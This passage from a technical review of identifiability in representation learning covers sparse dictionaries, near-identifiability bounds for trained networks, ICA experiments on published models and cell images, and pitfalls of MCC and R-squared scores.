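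They also apply the theorem to dictionary learning, the classical problem behind sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for interpretable features inside neural networks. The model describes a network's activations as a weighted sum of features, with at most s active at once. There can be more features than measurements. If every set of 2s columns of the decoder matrix is linearly independent, the features are identifiable up to order and scale.

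When s = 1, the activations lie on separate lines through the origin, one for each feature. When s is larger, they lie on overlapping planes or higher-dimensional spaces. Any map that fits must be linear and carry these spaces to one another. Each feature's axis is the intersection of all the spaces that contain it, so the map also carries axes to axes.

The theorem assumes that every combination of up to s features has a positive probability. In a language model, many pairs of features may never be active together. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the condition on the columns either. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking that condition after training, which is computationally hard to do exactly but possible with approximate bounds. Passing the check excludes only alternative solutions that meet the same conditions.

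### Predicting unseen conditions

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework of Squires and Ravikumar to data from several known conditions. A single map must relate the two models' latents in all conditions. A map does this exactly when it matches the densities in a reference condition and preserves the differences in log density between conditions. The iVAE's linear step uses these same differences.

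If the conditions vary in too few directions, the linear step still determines part of the latent space. In the earlier example, with three latents and means that differ only in the first coordinate, z₁ is identifiable up to an affine map.

Yi and colleagues also ask when models that agree on the observed conditions must agree on new ones. Without further assumptions, they can disagree, because a new condition could have any natural parameters. Now suppose that the effects of different actions on the natural parameters add up. If the baseline mean is (0, 0) and two separate actions give means of (1, 0) and (1, 2), applying both actions gives (2, 2). In the model rotated by 45 degrees, the combined mean is (0, 2.83), which is the same point after the rotation. Both models predict the same images, so predicting the result of the combined actions doesn't require the permutation step.

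The result also allows actions to interact. If ten actions interact only in pairs, the baseline, the ten single actions and the 45 pairs determine the data distribution for all 1,024 combinations. These 56 conditions can't show whether three actions together have a further effect, so the prediction for larger combinations depends on assuming that they don't.

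## Imperfect fits and finite data (2024 to 2026)

The theorems so far compare models that give exactly the same data distribution. Two trained networks never do, because the data are finite and training stops short of the best fit. This would matter little if models with similar distributions always had representations that were close to linear maps or permutations of each other. Whether they do depends on how we measure the difference between distributions and on which functions the model allows.

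### Nearly equal predictions, unrelated representations

If two softmax classifiers or language models make exactly the same predictions, their last layers differ only by an invertible matrix. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and two co-authors prove that nearly matching predictions do not guarantee this, even approximately. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x) over inputs x and answers y drawn from the first model, p.

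The construction starts from a model whose class vectors g(y) all have the same length ρ. Each image's representation f(x) is closest in angle to the vector of its most likely class. The second model exchanges the vectors among the classes and moves each representation with its most likely class, keeping the representation's length and its angle to that class's vector.

Take four classes in two dimensions.

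| Class | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0° |
| B | 90° | 180° |
| C | 180° | 90° |
| D | 270° | 270° |

Suppose every representation has length one and points exactly along its class vector. With ρ = 10, both models give each image's own class a probability of 0.9999, and the divergence between the models is about 0.0005. With ρ = 20, the divergence is about 0.00000004. But no linear map relates the two models' representations. The representations of A and C images point in opposite directions in the first model and are perpendicular in the second, but a linear map would keep them opposite. The best linear map explains only half of the variance.

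The models disagree about improbable classes. For an image of class A, the first model makes B about 22,000 times as likely as C, and the second makes C about 22,000 times as likely as B. The exact theorem relies on such ratios, but the divergence weights each of them by the probability of the class, which here is at most 1 in 22,000.

In a simulation of the construction, Nielsen and co-authors raised ρ from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at or below 0.001.

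The same problem affects the training loss. If every training image has a single label, the loss can approach zero but never reach it, because a softmax gives probability one only with infinite logits. Two models can have losses arbitrarily close to zero without having linearly related representations. A similar problem may arise in language models, since often only a few next words are plausible.

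The experiment on real images supports a weaker claim, that similar performance doesn't imply similar representations. Nielsen and co-authors trained a ResNet-18 with a two-dimensional representation on CIFAR-10 more than once. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The divergence between the runs was about 1.1, however, so their predictions were not nearly equal.

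### Comparing log probabilities instead

A different distance between the predictions does control the representations. Choose a reference class y₀, and let s(y) be the standard deviation, over the inputs, of the log odds of y against y₀. The main term of the distance is the largest value, over classes y, of

SDₓ[log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y)],

together with the same expression for the log probability of y₀. A second term exchanges the roles of inputs and classes. Two further terms, which carry a very small weight in the experiments, compare the standard deviations themselves.

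The distance now gives improbable classes as much weight as probable ones. It works because the log odds, (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x), are linear in f(x). If the rescaled log odds of two models differ by almost a constant, an almost linear map relates their representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' log odds is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity is 0 when a rotation and a rescaling of coordinates make the log odds match, and it cannot exceed 1.

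The bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 runs were 1.55 apart. In simulations with two-dimensional representations, wider networks gave smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to imply this. The simulations included only networks with more than 90% accuracy.

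### How much the later layers stretch distances

Nelson and colleagues consider a different kind of imperfection. They keep unlimited data and perfect training but ask for agreement only up to an error ε. A representation f is ε-nearly identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two optimal solutions f and f′, some map h in the class satisfies

‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for almost every input x. With ε = 0 this is the earlier definition of statistical identifiability.

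Their first theorem concerns layers in the middle of a network. Write the whole network as g(f(x)), where f gives the representation and g stands for the later layers. Suppose that training determines the output g(f(x)) uniquely. A masked autoencoder, for example, fills in hidden parts of an image, and the squared error has a single best answer, the average of all completions given the visible parts. Suppose also that g is smooth and injective, and that it changes the distance between nearby points by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. Then f is nearly identifiable up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with

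ε = c√(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the diameter of the set of representations, and c depends only on its dimension.

The proof again uses the map between two models' latents. If g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), then T = g′⁻¹∘g takes f(x) to f′(x). Both g and g′⁻¹ stretch small distances by at most 1 + L, so T stretches them by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². The proof assumes that the representations fill a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of them. The limit therefore holds for long distances too, and T changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ. By a 2001 theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä, such a map is close to one that preserves distances exactly.

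The bound is very loose because the constant c is large, about 18.8 in three dimensions. If the later layers change distances by up to 1%, ε is 2.7 times the diameter of the whole set, so the bound guarantees nothing. L has to be below 0.0014 to bring ε below one diameter. The theorem is better read as a prediction that agreement improves as L falls than as a guarantee for a real network.

Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to the middle layers of language models, but their argument has a gap. They take the last hidden layer as the output, but training determines that layer only up to an invertible matrix. If g is the identity, then L = 0, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the last layer is unique up to a rotation. We could repair the argument by using the log odds as the output, but then g includes the final layer of weights, and this larger map must also nearly preserve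 distances.

To test the prediction, they trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits, with two latents and orthogonal weight matrices. The activation function multiplied negative inputs by a number α between 0 and 1. A three-layer decoder then has a stretching factor of at most 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5 and 1.4 for α = 0.9. As the measured stretching decreased, the error of the best rigid map between the two latent spaces fell towards zero, although reconstruction was imperfect. At α = 1 the network is linear, so we would expect good agreement there even without the new theorem.

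### ICA on trained networks

A second theorem carries near-agreement through the permutation step. If a representation is ε-nearly identifiable up to an invertible linear map, then whitening followed by ICA makes it nearly identifiable up to reordering and sign changes, with an error of

Kε + K′ε².

Whitening turns the linear map into a rotation, but it magnifies the error in directions where the representation varies little. ICA then looks for the rotation at which a measure such as kurtosis reaches a peak. A small error in the data can move a flat peak much further than a sharp one, so K and K′ grow as the peak flattens. For Gaussian representations there is no peak, and the theorem doesn't apply.

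The theorem requires only that ICA have a clear optimum that is unique up to order and sign. The components don't have to be independent, so two runs can find the same axes even if those axes correspond to no true factor.

Nelson and colleagues tested both steps on published networks, comparing pairs with the same type of architecture and the same training data. The table gives the average distance between matched representations, divided by the diameter. For the first column, they only reordered coordinates and changed signs. For the rigid and linear columns, they used the best map of each kind, fitted using both networks. For the last column, they applied ICA to each network separately and then matched the components.

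| Pair | Reordering | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, a classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

For the first pair of masked autoencoders, ICA closed 59% of the gap between reordering and the best rigid map. For Pythia it closed only 25%, so the ICA components agreed little better than the raw coordinates did. The linear result for Pythia is less impressive than it looks, because dividing by the diameter makes all the errors small, and even a well-chosen constant prediction would score at most 0.71. The researchers measured the errors on the networks' own training data.

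### Sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders, unlike ICA, can learn more features than the representation has dimensions. Squires and Ravikumar proved that these features are unique when the reconstruction is exact, but trained autoencoders only reconstruct approximately and may use the wrong number of features.

Suppose a network has 1,000 perpendicular features that are equally common and equally strong, and one is active at a time. A dictionary with room for 500 reconstructs the activations equally well whichever 500 it stores. If two runs each stored 500 independently and at random, they would share about 250, even though no other set of 500 would give a better reconstruction.

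A dictionary with more entries than there are true features causes a different error. Suppose two perpendicular features v₁ and v₂, each of strength one, often occur together. Representing v₁ + v₂ with the true features takes two weights that sum to 2, while a third dictionary entry, (v₁ + v₂)/√2, needs a single weight of about 1.41. Training that penalizes the sum of the weights therefore favors adding the combined feature. Every run might find it, so the dictionary could be stable across runs and still contain a feature that did not generate the data.

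### Decoders that nearly preserve distances

To recover the true latents, Nelson and colleagues add assumptions about how the data arose. The true latents must be independent and non-Gaussian, the true decoder must also stretch distances by a limited factor, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly. ICA then recovers the latents approximately, up to order and sign.

Slightly blurred images of a white square on a black background show when this is plausible. If only the square's position varies, a small step to the right changes the image by the same amount wherever the square is, so the decoder preserves distances up to a constant factor. If the square's size also varies, the factor is no longer constant. A square four times as wide has edges four times as long, so the same small step produces an image twice as far from the original, since distance is the square root of the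 summed squared changes.

In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) had already studied decoders that approximately preserve distances, but they limited the average distortion instead of the worst. If a decoder preserves all small distances exactly, its matrix of derivatives is a rotation or reflection at every point. Their quantity Θ measures how far, on average over the latent space, this matrix and its inverse are from a rotation.

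The distance-dependent rotation that showed the standard VAE is not identifiable has a large Θ, because it turns neighboring points by different angles if their distances from the origin differ. At distance 1 from the origin, it stretches space by a factor of 2.4 in one direction and squeezes it by the same factor in another.

Among all models that fit the data exactly, Buchholz and Schölkopf choose the one whose decoder has the inverse closest to preserving distances. They prove that its latents equal

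Az + b + h(z),

where A is a rotation and the average size of h is at most a constant times Θ. This uses a result from the mathematics of elastic materials. If a deformation looks almost like a rotation near every point, it is close to one single rotation overall. The local rotations can't drift gradually from place to place without stretching the material.

Running ICA on these latents then gives an MCC of at least 1 − CΘ² when Θ is small. Θ is squared because a small uncorrelated error lowers the correlation in proportion to the error's square. For example, if a recovered latent is z plus an uncorrelated error a tenth as large, the correlation is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. The bound requires independent latents that fill a connected region, and an ICA measure that can detect each of them. The proof shows that a suitable ICA optimum exists but doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find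 it. Finding the decoder that best preserves distances is also hard in practice, and the theorem assumes unlimited data.

Buchholz and Schölkopf contrast this with results for polynomial and piecewise linear decoders. These families can approximate any continuous injective decoder, including those that make the latents unidentifiable, so a small violation of the assumptions can invalidate the result. Their example has two Gaussian latents and a piecewise linear decoder that approximates the distance-dependent rotation. The theorem of Kivva and colleagues identifies this decoder up to an affine map. Buchholz and Schölkopf trained a ReLU VAE starting from the true decoder and its inverse, but it moved away from them and learned a plain rotation or reflection of the data. The difference in fit was too small to outweigh the VAE's bias toward simple functions.

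### Factors in rendered scenes and cells

Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on four image datasets with known factors. They measured modularity, which is 1 if each learned latent contains information about only one factor. Averaged over the datasets, ICA raised modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE, the best of three specialized methods. The gain was large on the simple Shapes3D images, from 0.34 to 0.79, but slight on photographs of a real robot arm, from 0.42 to 0.44.

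In their full results, the amount of information about the factors was the same before and after ICA, as expected from an invertible linear map, so ICA only found better axes. The full results also include autoencoders with discrete latents, one of which, QLAE, had higher modularity on all four datasets, for example 0.95 on Shapes3D. All these comparisons used the true factors to select the models' settings.

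They then studied OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether disabling a gene changed the cells, but images from different experimental plates also differ for technical reasons. The researchers trained classifiers to tell altered cells from controls and tested them on plates not used in training. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random control, so guessing gives 0.5.

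| Gene | Original | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The random rotation is a good control because it keeps the same information and changes only the axes. ICA beat it for every gene, by 0.023 to 0.043. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit when a coordinate separates biological from technical variation. After ICA, the most useful quarter of the coordinates also had a larger advantage over the rest in predicting the gene's effect. The experiment shows that ICA's axes are useful for this task, but it can't show that they are the biological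 causes because the true factors are unknown.

### How many observations are enough

None of these near-identifiability theorems gives a sample size. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) gave the first finite-data bound for nonlinear ICA, according to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026). The bound applies to the classifier that Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proposed in 2018, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, so halving it takes four times as much data.

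Jiang claims a sharper result, but the proofs don't support it. The claim is that a number of observations proportional to d/(ε²D), apart from a term for the confidence level, is both necessary and sufficient to reach an MCC of 1 − ε with d latents. Here D is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the latents' distributions in any two conditions.

The assumption that D is positive is too weak. In the earlier example of three Gaussian latents whose means differ only in the first coordinate, D is positive, but no amount of data can separate the second latent from the third.

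The proof of sufficiency also contains an algebraic error. Its bound on the excess loss includes a term proportional to √(d/n), which a later step replaces with d/n. For ten latents and 10,000 observations, √(d/n) is 0.032 and d/n is 0.001. With the larger term restored, the rest of the argument gives an error that shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

The proof of necessity uses models that differ only in the signs of the latents' means, and its argument is that a learner must determine these signs. MCC does not depend on signs, so a learner can get a perfect score without determining any of them.

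The simulations don't confirm the predicted rate either. Going from 500 to 10,000 observations should have reduced the error by a factor of 4.5, but in the best of 15 training set-ups, the fitted trend implies a reduction of 0.4%. In one experiment, 5,000 observations were reported to be enough for an MCC of 0.90 with ten latents. In another with the same D and the same numbers of observations and latents, the reported MCC was between 0.35 and 0.47. The recommendation of about 500 observations per latent when D = 1 therefore has no reliable basis.

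### When the scores mislead

Even with plenty of data, R squared and MCC can be misleading. The table shows four cases that we can calculate exactly. In all but the first, the true latents are independent Gaussians with variance one.

| Learned latents | R squared | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's position twice, when the robot's and the ball's positions have a correlation of 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
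| The cube of each latent | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| exp(2z) for each latent z | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Eight evenly spaced directions in the plane of two latents | 1.00 | At least 0.98 |

In the first row, both scores are high even though the model has learned nothing about the ball beyond what can be inferred from the robot's position. Correlation can also be high when each learned latent mixes the true ones. If each learned latent is one true latent plus half of the other, MCC is 0.89 when the true latents are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8.

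The second and third rows show the opposite error. The model separates the latents perfectly but distorts their scales nonlinearly, and it scores lower than some models that mix them. Rank correlation solves this when the distortion is an increasing or decreasing function, but not when a method recovers a latent only as its square. If the distribution of z is symmetric about zero, the correlation between z and z² is zero with either measure.

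The last row concerns the number of latents. With eight directions 22.5 degrees apart, one always lies within 11.25 degrees of each true axis, however we rotate the set. The search over pairings picks the two closest directions and ignores the other six, most of which are strongly mixed. Large dictionaries of features have the same advantage. With too few latents, the MCC depends on which latents we average over. A model that recovers five of ten true latents perfectly has an MCC of 0.5 if we average over the true latents and 1 if we average over the learned ones.

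The pairing must also use each latent only once. Jiang instead defines MCC by pairing every learned latent with the true latent it matches best. A model that learned ten copies of one true latent would then get a perfect score.

R squared has a related weakness when the model has extra latents. Suppose the true latents are z₁ and z₂, and the model learns both of them and their product. A linear regression predicts the true latents perfectly from these three, but no linear map of the true latents gives the product. A second regression, from the true latents to the learned ones, reveals the mismatch.

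Small samples raise both scores. With 20 observations, two unrelated Gaussian variables have an average absolute correlation of 0.19, and choosing the best pairing among many raises it further. A regression on 50 unrelated coordinates with 101 observations has an expected R squared of 0.5. Fitting the regression and choosing the pairing on one part of the data, then computing the scores on another, removes most of this increase.
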